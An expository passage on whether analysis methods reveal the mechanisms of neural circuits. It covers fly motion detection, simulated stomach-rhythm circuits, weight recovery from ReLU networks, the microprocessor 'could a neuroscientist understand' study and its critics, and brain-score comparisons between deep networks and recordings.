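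In flies, researchers have since recorded from the first direction-selective neurons in the visual pathway. The debate was whether these cells amplify responses to motion in their preferred direction, as Reichardt proposed, or suppress responses to motion in the opposite direction, as in Horace Barlow and William Levick's model of the rabbit retina. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, found both mechanisms in T4 cells, which handle moving light edges, with each in a different part of the receptive field. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* assigns the amplifying and suppressing steps to particular types of input cell. In T5 cells, which handle moving dark edges, Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, found only suppression.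 The laboratories used different methods, which may explain some of the difference. If the difference is real, a single fly brain uses two mechanisms to produce similar direction-selective responses.

### Twenty million models of a stomach rhythm

The motion models differ in their steps. Circuits can also share the same steps and wiring diagram but differ in the strengths of their parts. The best-known demonstration concerns the pyloric rhythm, which a small cluster of neurons generates to move the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. A pacemaker group fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. The cycle repeats about every second and a half.

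Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells, one for each group, and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to override almost everything else in the receiving cell, which makes 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of cells. They ran every set of synapse strengths with every combination of cells, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

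About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2% of the total, included all 150 combinations of cells and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength from zero to the maximum.

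A margin of two standard deviations allows cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so two circuits could both pass even if one ran twice as fast as the other. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most synapses still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from a different kind of model. Even among circuits selected for similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

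*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* partly explains why different mechanisms can produce the same responses. A circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has independent features, so many parameter settings must produce the same rhythm. The paper also describes how disturbing the circuit can help distinguish these settings. Injecting current shifts the timing of the bursts, and the size of the shift depends on connection strengths that can't be inferred from the undisturbed rhythm.

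The simulations show what could work, and Prinz and colleagues presented the variation between real animals as a prediction. Some measurements already supported it, with severalfold differences between animals in the ion channels of the same identified neuron. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, draws on the group's own experiments and models to examine critically whether real circuits are so loosely constrained. Prinz and colleagues also note that a lobster's circuit must keep working when chemical signals change its cells and synapses, which might eliminate many of the 452,516 simulated circuits.

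The rhythm did constrain some properties of the circuit. The synapse from LP to PY was weak in almost every circuit that passed, as it is in the animal. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens, the second-lowest nonzero setting, in only 0.1% of them. The three speed groups also used different pacemakers, so the speed of the rhythm gives some information about the cell that drives it.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, recommend studying all the models that fit and asking what they have in common, rather than fitting one model and interpreting its parts. The full model of the stomach circuit has 31 parameters (eight ion-channel conductances in each of three cells, plus seven synapses), far too many for researchers to try every combination. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural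 dynamics* instead trains a neural network on simulations to estimate which parameter settings are consistent with a recording. Researchers can use the resulting probability distribution over all 31 parameters to find out which changes compensate for one another. The distribution can only include mechanisms that the model allows, so it will not reveal anything in the real circuit that the equations leave out.

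### Recovering a network's weights from its answers

Input-output data can reveal far more about some artificial networks than these examples suggest. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, someone who can only choose inputs and read the outputs can recover the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and every weight between units.

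Their method depends on the nonlinear function. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network therefore changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, when the rate changes. Each unit leaves a crease in the output along the inputs where its total is zero. The units of Circuit 1 left no creases, which is why we could replace them with their sum and difference. Doing this to a layer of ReLUs would generally put the creases in the wrong places.

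Suppose the network has two inputs, *x* and *y*. A first-layer unit with total input *x* has its crease along the vertical line *x* = 0. Creases from the first layer are always straight. A second-layer unit has total input *y* + 0.5 ReLU(*x*) − 1, where *y* arrives through another first-layer unit that stays on throughout. Its crease is the horizontal line *y* = 1 to the left of *x* = 0, where ReLU(*x*) is zero, and the sloping line *y* = 1 − 0.5*x* to the right. The crease bends where it crosses the first unit's crease, and the size of the change in slope, 0.5, is the weight between the two units relative to the weight on *y*.

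The algorithm looks for these creases and bends:

1. It queries the network at points along long random lines, and homes in on the places where the output's rate of change jumps.
2. Around each of these places it finds more points on the same crease and fits a flat surface through them.
3. It checks whether the crease continues along that surface far away. If so, the crease belongs to a first-layer unit, and the equation of the surface gives the unit's weights, except for their overall size and sign.
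4. It follows the remaining creases to where they cross the ones it has already identified, and measures the bends. These give the weights of the next layer and settle the missing signs. It then repeats this step for deeper layers.

Two ambiguities always remain. Reordering the units in a layer does not change the network's outputs, and neither does doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias while halving its outgoing weights. These ambiguities don't matter much, since the parts and their relations stay the same. Some networks have others. For example, if one unit is off whenever another is on, small changes to the weight between them may not affect any output, so no query can measure that weight.

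The proof therefore assumes that the creases of any two connected units cross. It also assumes that the network is a fully connected ReLU network and that every crease changes the output, and it excludes a vanishingly small set of special cases. Moore's positive result relies on similar assumptions, since the experimenter can identify the machine because they already know what kind of machine it is.

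In experiments, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks very accurately, except for a small fraction of weights that the method could not identify. Some of the networks had learned to recognize handwritten digits, but all were small, with most layers only ten units wide. The method fails when the outputs are noisy or when the network uses a smooth nonlinear function, of the kind common in language models, because such a function leaves no creases. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) compares the method with one by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which needs far fewer queries but takes longer to run and requires knowing the network's architecture in advance.

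Someone who recovers all of a network's weights has a working copy and can run any experiment on it, but may still be unable to say how it works. Gao and Ganguli make this point about artificial networks, whose connections, activity, learning rule and training data are all available. They borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, under which people understand a set of equations when they can say something about the solutions without solving the equations. Someone who can predict what a network will do only by running it does not yet understand it in this sense.

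In a very small network, the step from weights to understanding is easy. Suppose the queries reveal two units that receive the numbers *a* and *b*, one with weights 1 and −1, the other with −1 and 1, and an output that adds them:

output = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Whichever number is larger, one unit gives the difference and the other gives zero, so the network computes the distance between *a* and *b*. From this, anyone can predict that adding 5 to both numbers will leave the output unchanged, without running the network. But in a digit-recognition network with 784 input pixels, a first layer of just ten units has 7,840 weights. Knowing the task does not explain how the network works either, because networks can solve the same task with different algorithms.

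## What happened when neuroscience methods were applied to a microprocessor?

Someone can have complete access to a system and still not understand it, as Gao and Ganguli noted of artificial networks. To test whether neuroscience's methods would provide that understanding, researchers need a system that somebody already understands, and a computer is an obvious choice. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined neuroscientists who come across a computer and study it as they would a brain. One puts a cap of electrodes on the motherboard and sees more high-frequency activity near the disk controller whenever the computer uses its disk. Others build a heat camera and find that arithmetic warms the processor. They compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and can then diagnose the fault in other machines. A neurophysiologist lowers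 a fine electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. A neuropsychologist collects computers with hammer damage and shows that the display needs the video card. Most of these findings are true and the diagnosis is useful, but nobody in the story can explain how the computer works.

Brown made up the results, so the story only illustrates a worry. Jonas and Kording tested it with real analyses of a simulated chip. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the impasse they wanted to escape, in which neuroscientists need the right data to test their algorithms but need tested algorithms to tell whether the data will be useful.

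### The chip, and what engineers know about it

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already mapped it, much as anatomists map a brain. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wires with software and by hand. Their wiring diagram contains 3,510 transistors, plus 1,018 of a simpler supporting kind that they inferred because they could not see them. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. Since every transistor follows the same known rule, the diagram was enough to build a simulator in which a researcher can read or change any transistor at any time.

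Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and the joystick hardware was missing. Each recording therefore covers ten seconds of a game starting up.

Engineers understand this chip as a machine that repeats a short cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals that switch the right parts on and off. Those parts then carry out the instruction. They include registers, which each hold one byte, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. To add 5 points to a score of 20, for example, a game can use three instructions. The first copies the 20 from memory into a register called the accumulator. The second sends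 the 20 and the 5 through the adder and puts the sum, 25, back in the accumulator. The third copies the 25 to memory. To move a character five pixels to the right, the game can use the same three instructions with a different memory address. The adder's transistors are therefore not specific to scores or characters.

This account works at every scale from the arithmetic unit down to single transistors, and Jonas and Kording used it as their standard of success. They did not expect any one method to produce the full account, but they hoped the methods would lead toward it.

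### Wiring and lesions

The researchers first analyzed only the wiring diagram, using a statistical method they had earlier developed to find cell types in connectomes. The method groups parts that tend to make the same kinds of connection, over similar distances, with members of the other groups. They applied it to the area around three of the chip's registers.

Several of the groups matched roles an engineer would recognize. One contained the "clocked" transistors, which store bits in time with the regular pulse that synchronizes the chip. Two others contained transistors with one terminal wired to ground, most of which help to turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Another controlled when the three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so it would be wrong to treat the groups as different kinds of part, as the phrase "cell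 type" suggests. The groups also do not show what the registers are for.

Yet the same diagram had been enough to simulate the whole chip, so it is possible to reproduce everything the chip does without knowing that it contains an adder. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which builds partly on the microprocessor study, defines reverse engineering a system as summarizing it in a way that is both faithful and compressed. The simulator is faithful, but it doesn't meet this definition because it isn't compressed. The list of transistor groups doesn't meet it either, since it leaves out the computation, though it is compressed.

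In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

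A neuroscientist who damages a brain region and abolishes one behaviour but not others may conclude that the region is specialized for that behaviour. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that some of the 186 transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong, even though the chip was on sale years before anyone wrote the game. Jonas and Kording explain that these transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program might use. They did not trace why each lesion stopped only one game, but one possible reason is that the game's start-up code contains an instruction that the other two never use. A fault in decoding that instruction would stop only that game. Testing a fourth game that uses the instruction would make the apparent specialization disappear.

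### Recordings from single transistors, groups and regions

To make tuning curves, the researchers counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. For every pixel that Space Invaders drew, they counted a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps, then plotted the average count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single smooth peak, as many sensory neurons do, and others had more complicated curves.

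None of the five transistors whose tuning curves Jonas and Kording published is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If the program cleared its memory while the screen was dark and drew bright shapes later, for example, a transistor active during the clearing would appear tuned to dark pixels. In receptive-field mapping, experimenters guard against such coincidences by showing random stimuli that they control. Here the pixels were the chip's own output, so anything that changed along with the picture could produce a tuning curve.

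The researchers next analyzed transistors as a group. They picked 64 with close to average activity and noted which of them switched on together during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Although most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently, data shuffled to simulate independence badly mispredicted how often many transistors switched on at once.

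Weak correlations between pairs of units are compatible with strong correlations across the whole group. In a made-up example, each of 64 units fires at random in 2% of time steps, and a shared signal makes all of them fire in one step out of every thousand. The correlation between any two units is only about 0.05, which is easy to dismiss. Yet all 64 fire together once every thousand steps, which would practically never happen if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings from neurons and have hoped that it would reveal how the neurons interact. The chip's transistors interact in a very simple way and give similar statistics, so the combination is weak evidence for any particular kind of interaction.

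Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of a region instead of single cells. To imitate them, the researchers averaged the switching of all transistors around a point on the chip, giving nearby ones more weight, and smoothed the result over time. The averages looked much like brain signals. Their power fell with frequency in roughly the way it does in the brain, which some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a boundary between order and disorder. Different regions of the chip also had different rhythms. Neuroscientists have proposed that such rhythms show how brain regions compute and communicate, but on the chip they are by-products of the computation. The resemblance surprised the researchers, who had expected the chip's activity to be concentrated at far fewer frequencies.

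They then used the regional averages to look for influences between regions. The method, Granger causality, compares two predictions of a region's activity *Y*:

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*Y*ₜ₋₂ + … + error

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*Y*ₜ₋₂ + … + *b*₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*X*ₜ₋₂ + … + error

If adding the past activity of another region, *X*, clearly reduces the error in predicting *Y*, then *X* is said to "Granger-cause" *Y*. The version used on the microprocessor also includes the other regions in both equations, so it measures only what *X* adds to their predictions. The test still measures only prediction, and *X* can help predict *Y* without affecting it, as a barometer's past readings help predict rain.

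Because every region they chose was a known part of the chip, the researchers could check the resulting arrows.

| Result of the analysis | What happens on the chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong | Wrong, they work independently |
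| The accumulator does not affect the registers during Pitfall | Wrong, it does |

A researcher without the wiring diagram could not have told the correct rows from the wrong ones. Even a correct set of arrows would show only that one region affects another, not what the decoder does to the status bits or why.

### Six components and 25 known signals

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Neuroscientists who record from thousands of cells often look for a few shared patterns that account for most of the activity. Jonas and Kording did this with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of activity as the product of two smaller ones:

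*X* ≈ *W* *H*

In this case, *X* holds every transistor's activity over 100,000 time steps. One of the smaller tables holds six time courses, and the other gives the amount of each time course in each transistor's activity. No amount can be negative, so the time courses can be added together but not subtracted. For example, if two of the time courses are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a transistor's activity of (0, 2, 1) is twice the first plus the second.

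The researchers compared the six time courses from Space Invaders with 25 signals on the chip whose purpose they knew. The 6502 runs on a two-phase clock, and two of the time courses matched its two clock signals, one of which is high whenever the other is low. A third closely followed the read-write signal, which shows whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

This was the study's best result, because the method used activity alone to pick out signals that the chip uses. Jonas and Kording still judged that it gave no important insight into how the processor handles information. It shows that the chip works in regular steps and alternates between reading and writing, but not what the chip reads or what it does with that information. The result also depended on knowledge that nobody has about a brain. The researchers chose six components because that number gave the most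 interpretable results, and they recognized the clock because it was on their list of 25 signals. Without the list, the clock would have looked like one more rhythm, and the same study had shown that regional rhythms can be by-products.

### Was the test fair?

Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, call the study's results "extremely sobering and a shock to the research community". Some neuroscientists were less persuaded. In a public question-and-answer session (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *PLOS Science Wednesday*), Jonas reported that one reaction was that the paper had "simply shown you are a bad experimentalist".

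This criticism has some merit, since the experiments isolated no single operation. Starting a game mixes fetching, decoding, adding, comparing and storing. A better experiment would have the chip add many pairs of numbers. A transistor that switches on exactly when the first column produces a carry would then stand out. The experimenter could block that carry and check whether 1 + 1 comes out as 0 while 1 + 2 still gives 3. This would teach the experimenter much more about the transistor's job than checking whether Donkey Kong starts.

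Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code. They chose not to write special programs because nobody can program an animal. This only partly justifies the choice, because neuroscientists do put great effort into designing tasks and stimuli that separate one process from another, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. The study is therefore good evidence that huge recordings of an uninformative task do not reveal a mechanism, but weaker evidence about the same methods in a well-designed experiment.

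Security researchers who study unfamiliar processors can choose what code to run. In *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents plans experiments on a processor, writes test programs, measures how they run, and uses the results to improve the next round. The agents identify details of the processor's internal design without seeing inside it. But they have an advantage over Brown's imaginary neuroscientists, because people have written a great deal about how processors usually work.

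Another complaint was that the study used its methods naively. For example, the factorization allowed only for additive relationships, although transistors are strongly nonlinear. The researchers acknowledge that they were checking "the naïve use" of common techniques and that newer ones might do better. In the question session, Jonas said that many critics accepted the case against every method except the one they used. Kording answered a general question about methods that infer connections from brain activity, which include Granger causality. He said that the statisticians who work on these methods know that the results are not causal, but that every experimenter he had discussed them with wanted to read the results as causal. If such readings are as common as he suggests, the study is a fair test of common practice, though not of what a careful specialist could achieve.

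A neuroscientist raises a deeper objection in the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*. Engineers deliberately separate the layers of a computer, so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors and a chip designer can work without knowing about the game. A single transistor's activity therefore probably has little to do with what is on the screen. Brains and artificial neural networks have no such separation. Learning improves the whole system's behaviour by gradually adjusting its parts, and the neuroscientist suggests that this ties the parts' activity to things in the outside world.

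In support of this, the essay lists what neuroscientists have achieved. They have found cells in human patients that respond to one familiar person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. They can erase particular memories in animals and read an animal's future path from its brain activity. Researchers who apply similar methods to language models have found many units and features they can interpret, and can change a model's behaviour by turning these up or down. The microprocessor study produced no comparable results.

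This argument explains well why the tuning curves and lesions were misleading, but it does not show that the methods reveal mechanisms in systems that learn. The essayist counts it as success when researchers find internal variables that track the world and can use them to steer behaviour, but concedes that no one has thoroughly explained how a brain or a language model produces an outcome. Some evidence from trained networks also casts doubt on the methods. Lindsay reviews several studies in which the units with the strongest tuning mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and in some cases strong tuning went with worse performance.

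Jonas and Kording anticipated part of the objection. They accept that tuning curves may be easier to justify in brains, where areas seem more specialized, but they note that closer studies of those areas keep finding very mixed responses. They also say the chip should have been easier to study because it has one type of transistor while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has no randomness, and it never reorganizes itself after damage. A learned system might still contain general-purpose parts that, like an adder, serve many tasks, and those parts would be just as easy to mislabel.

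The engineer's account may also not be the right standard for a brain. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, attributes our understanding of computers to engineers' ability to translate between levels of description, from features to instructions to modules and so on down to transistors, with each level less approximate than the one above. The methods tested on the chip do not provide such a translation. Coward expects brains to have a comparable hierarchy because evolution, like engineering, favours systems that save resources and can change one function without disturbing the others. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is less sure, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules like this. If it does not, a method could fail to find a hierarchy in the brain because there is none, but that would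 not explain the failure on the chip, which does have one.

### What has worked better on the chip

Jonas and Kording largely agree with their critics that the study lacked hypotheses. They say that if they had known to expect adders, they could have looked for them. Krauss and Schilling, who study tinnitus, make the same point but doubt that testing one verbal hypothesis after another would be enough. They want neuroscientists to build models that perform the task, then compare the models' internal activity with the brain's. Brown had similarly concluded from his story that neuroscience needs a shared theory of how the brain's elements work together, like circuit theory in electronics.

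Hardware engineers show how much such a theory helps. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites several methods for recovering a chip's functional modules from a plain list of its gates and connections, some of them published years before the microprocessor study. One approach matches parts of the circuit against templates. These engineers work from the same kind of data as the wiring analysis of the 6502, but they know what digital circuits tend to contain. This suggests that the study lacked theory rather than data.

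Benster proposes working upwards by experiment instead. A researcher would set the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with small groups until the logic gates became clear, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Finally, the researcher would use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together. Nobody seems to have done this on the 6502. The researcher would need to tell where one module ends and the next begins, which is easy on a chip with labelled parts but may be very hard in a brain.

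Kording returned to the chip to see whether a computer could learn to recognize cause and effect in its activity. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first established the true influences by experiment, because the wiring diagram shows which transistors are connected but not which way an influence runs. They changed the state of one transistor in the middle of a short stretch of a game and recorded which others behaved differently during the next half clock cycle. They repeated this for every transistor with distinct activity, in 320 stretches of the game.

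The experiment also showed that a transistor's influence depends on timing. One transistor affected a large part of the chip when disturbed at one moment, but few or almost no other transistors when disturbed at two earlier moments. Another had wires leading from it but affected nothing at the moment of the test. A lesion study that records only whether a game starts cannot detect these changes in influence.

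Wang and Kording then trained an artificial network on pairs of recordings from Donkey Kong, each labeled with whether the first transistor influenced the second. They tested it on transistors from the other half of the chip's list, using recordings with no disturbances. The network ranked pairs from most to least likely to be causal. For each causal pair, the researchers calculated what share of the pairs ranked at least as high were causal, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. In the first stretch of the game, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so a random ranking would score about 0.01.

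| Game | Correlation | Granger causality | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Pitfall | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Space Invaders | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

The network did about as well on the two games it had not seen in training, so it had apparently learned about the chip rather than about Donkey Kong. This clear improvement shows that the recordings contained more information about cause and effect than the standard methods extracted.

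Neuroscientists would find it hard to copy the approach, because the training required thousands of experiments in which the right answer was known. On simulated brain scans, the network again beat the standard methods in most cases, but it did less well when the simulated brain behaved very differently from those in its training data. A network trained on simulations could therefore fail on real brains without anyone noticing. Even a network with a perfect score would produce only a list of which transistors influence which others within half a clock cycle, without identifying registers or addition.

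The chip has since become the kind of test bed its first investigators hoped for. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey of data for testing methods that infer causes, includes it among the systems for which the correct answers are known.

### Testing the methods on trained networks instead

Lindsay accepts that neuroscience should test its tools but thinks trained artificial networks are better subjects than a chip. The networks offer the same complete access and share several basic properties with brains, such as learned connections and information spread over many units. A network only has to meet the assumptions of the method being tested. It does not have to work as a brain does, just as one method can be useful on two animal species that solve a task in different ways.

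Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which is an obvious drawback in a test system. Lindsay regards this as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without realizing. The researchers who factorized the chip's activity ran this risk when they chose the number of components for interpretability and matched the components with signals they already knew. Simple test systems with known answers may also favour methods that can find only simple mechanisms.

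In place of a known answer, Lindsay proposes what she calls experimentally-validated understanding. An analysis has to suggest a hypothesis about how the network works, and the researcher then tests it with a new experiment on the same network. There are four possible grades:

1. The analysis gives nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
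3. It suggests a specific experiment, but the experiment does not confirm the hypothesis.
4. It suggests a specific experiment, and the result confirms the hypothesis.

Her example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits in pictures with several kinds of visual noise. Demixed principal component analysis is meant to divide a layer's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If every pattern is still a mixture of the two, the method has failed on this network. If they separate, the researcher can hypothesize that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart. To test this, the researcher removes the noise patterns from the layer's activity and runs the rest of the network. If those patterns represent only noise, the network should now recognize digits better.

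Lindsay wants researchers to do this for many tools and many kinds of network, to choose the combinations in advance, and to publish the failures. Her paper is a plan, so it has no overall results to compare with the chip study's. It does describe an earlier study of networks with feedback connections, in which a common method of comparing activity patterns was sensitive to details unrelated to the networks' function. An analysis of how the activity changed over time gave more consistent answers. The chip study concluded that every method was insufficient, so it offers no similar contrast between tools.

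Lindsay's scheme would be hard to use for assessing some of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried, because most artificial networks have no natural rhythms or regional voltages. Her top grade is also easier to reach than their standard. If the digit network improves when the researcher removes the noise patterns, that confirms one prediction about what those patterns contribute, but it does not show how the network separates the digit from the noise. Several different circuits could pass the same test.

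## Does a model that predicts neural activity share the brain's mechanism?

As Krauss and Schilling recommended, many researchers already compare brains with models that perform a task, usually deep networks. Networks trained to recognize objects predict activity well beyond V1, and networks trained to predict the next word can predict brain activity in people who are reading or listening. Researchers have recently tested whether a high prediction score means that a network computes in the same way as the brain, by running the same comparisons on networks whose design they already know.

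### From activations to a brain score

To compute a brain score, a researcher shows the same pictures to a network and an animal, then predicts each neuron's responses from the activations in one layer of the network. Let **X** be a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit in the layer, and let **y** list one neuron's responses. The researcher looks for the list of weights **β** that minimizes

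‖**y** − **Xβ**‖² + λ‖**β**‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors, and the second is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, which penalizes large weights. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so without the penalty many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, but most would fail on new pictures. Statisticians call this method ridge regression. With a single unit, the best weight is Σ*xy*/(Σ*x*² + λ). If the unit's activations for two pictures are 1 and 2, and the neuron's responses are 2 and 4, the weight is 2 when λ is 0 and 1 when λ is 5.

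The researcher then predicts responses to pictures not used in the fitting and correlates the predictions with the real responses. The score for a brain area is usually the median or average correlation across its neurons, using the layer that predicts best. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies this method to human fMRI and macaque recordings, and tries 21 values of λ for every recording site.

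As with the V1 models, the score has to allow for variation between showings of the same picture. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest correlation a model can expect, known as the noise ceiling. If the true response varies across pictures with variance *s*², each showing adds noise with variance *v*, and the researcher averages *n* showings, then

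ceiling = √(*s*² / (*s*² + *v*/*n*))

For *s*² = 1, *v* = 4 and *n* = 4, the ceiling is about 0.71, so a model with a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.6/0.71, or about 0.85. In practice, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the data, and Maier and colleagues found that the common methods each underestimate it in some settings. Dividing by a ceiling that is too low inflates the model's score.

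### Comparing patterns without fitting weights

The main alternative to regression fits no weights at all. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher measures how much the activity patterns for each pair of pictures differ, once in the network and once in the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences. As *Representational geometry* explains, this avoids having to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same idea:

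CKA(**X**, **Y**) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

Here **X** holds the network's activations and **Y** the neurons' responses to the same pictures, with each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the similarity between each pair of pictures is the same in both systems, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the two systems' activity is uncorrelated.

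Two circuits can score perfectly on either method and still be wired differently. Circuits 1 and 2, the small linear circuits with identical outputs, are an example. The units are unconnected in Circuit 1 but excite each other in Circuit 2. The activities in Circuit 2 are the sum and difference of those in Circuit 1, so regression can predict each circuit's activity perfectly from the other's. Their CKA is also exactly 1, because taking the sum and difference simply doubles every similarity between activity patterns.

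The choice of pictures can also mislead. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows in simulations that two systems can have a high RSA score while classifying objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, if all the furry objects in a set of pictures are round and all the metal ones are angular, a system that responds to texture will group the pictures the same way as one that responds to shape.

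### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, appear to have been the first to test directly whether these scores can identify a network's architecture. They first noted that very different trained networks get nearly the same brain scores on macaque recordings, with a standard deviation across networks below 0.03 in three of four visual areas. Either the networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the method cannot separate good models from bad ones.

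To find out which, they replaced the brain with an artificial network and sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers. They then tested how well six architectures predicted these units' responses to 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). CORnet-S was recurrent, meaning activity can loop back through the same units. The last two were a vision transformer, which uses a step called attention to combine information from anywhere in the picture, and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolution nor attention. The responses contained no noise, and the correct architecture was always among the six, usually as a copy trained from a different random start.

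With regression, the correct architecture predicted best for most layers, but a wrong one predicted best for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain area might conclude that the area contains feedback loops. Kohitij Kar and colleagues reasoned this way in 2019 when they argued for recurrent connections in the brain's object-recognition pathway, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

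CKA ranked the correct architecture first in every case, though sometimes narrowly. To measure the size of the gap, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *w*)

where *c* is the correct architecture's score and *w* is the average score of the wrong ones. If *c* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero means that the correct architecture does no better than the others. The index was higher for deeper layers, and higher for realistic pictures than for the textures and noise that a leading benchmark uses for early visual areas. The textures and noise made up a set of only 135 pictures, against 3,000 or more in the other sets, which may explain part of the difference.

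Researchers don't expect their candidate models to include the brain's exact architecture. They more often want to know about its general design, such as whether it uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore removed the exact match and compared how well 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers predicted three other networks. With CKA, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly for one layer of the convolutional network VGG13, seven layers of the convolutional network ResNet34 and seven layers of a transformer. With regression, the corresponding numbers were three, six and one. Even where the averages differed, individual networks' scores overlapped between the groups for almost every layer, so the conclusion could depend on which networks a researcher tested.

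Another result suggests that higher brain scores might not help researchers recognize the right architecture. AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better, so even a model with the right architecture might score no higher than today's models. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from very different data.

Han and colleagues also offer an optimistic reading, in which both methods identified architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions and should improve with more natural pictures and more recorded neurons. Real experiments are far from those conditions. Han and colleagues estimate that matching the coverage of real recordings would mean sampling 1 to 200 units per layer instead of 3,000. They also recommend using pictures designed so that two particular architectures would respond differently. For instance,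 to test whether a system uses only small local filters, a researcher could check whether one part of a picture affects the response to a distant part.

### Twenty models of human judgment

A test like this is called model recovery. The researcher generates data from a known model, runs the usual analysis, and checks whether the analysis selects that model from a set of candidates. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a very large model recovery test with realistic noise. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million judgments from a dataset in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out.

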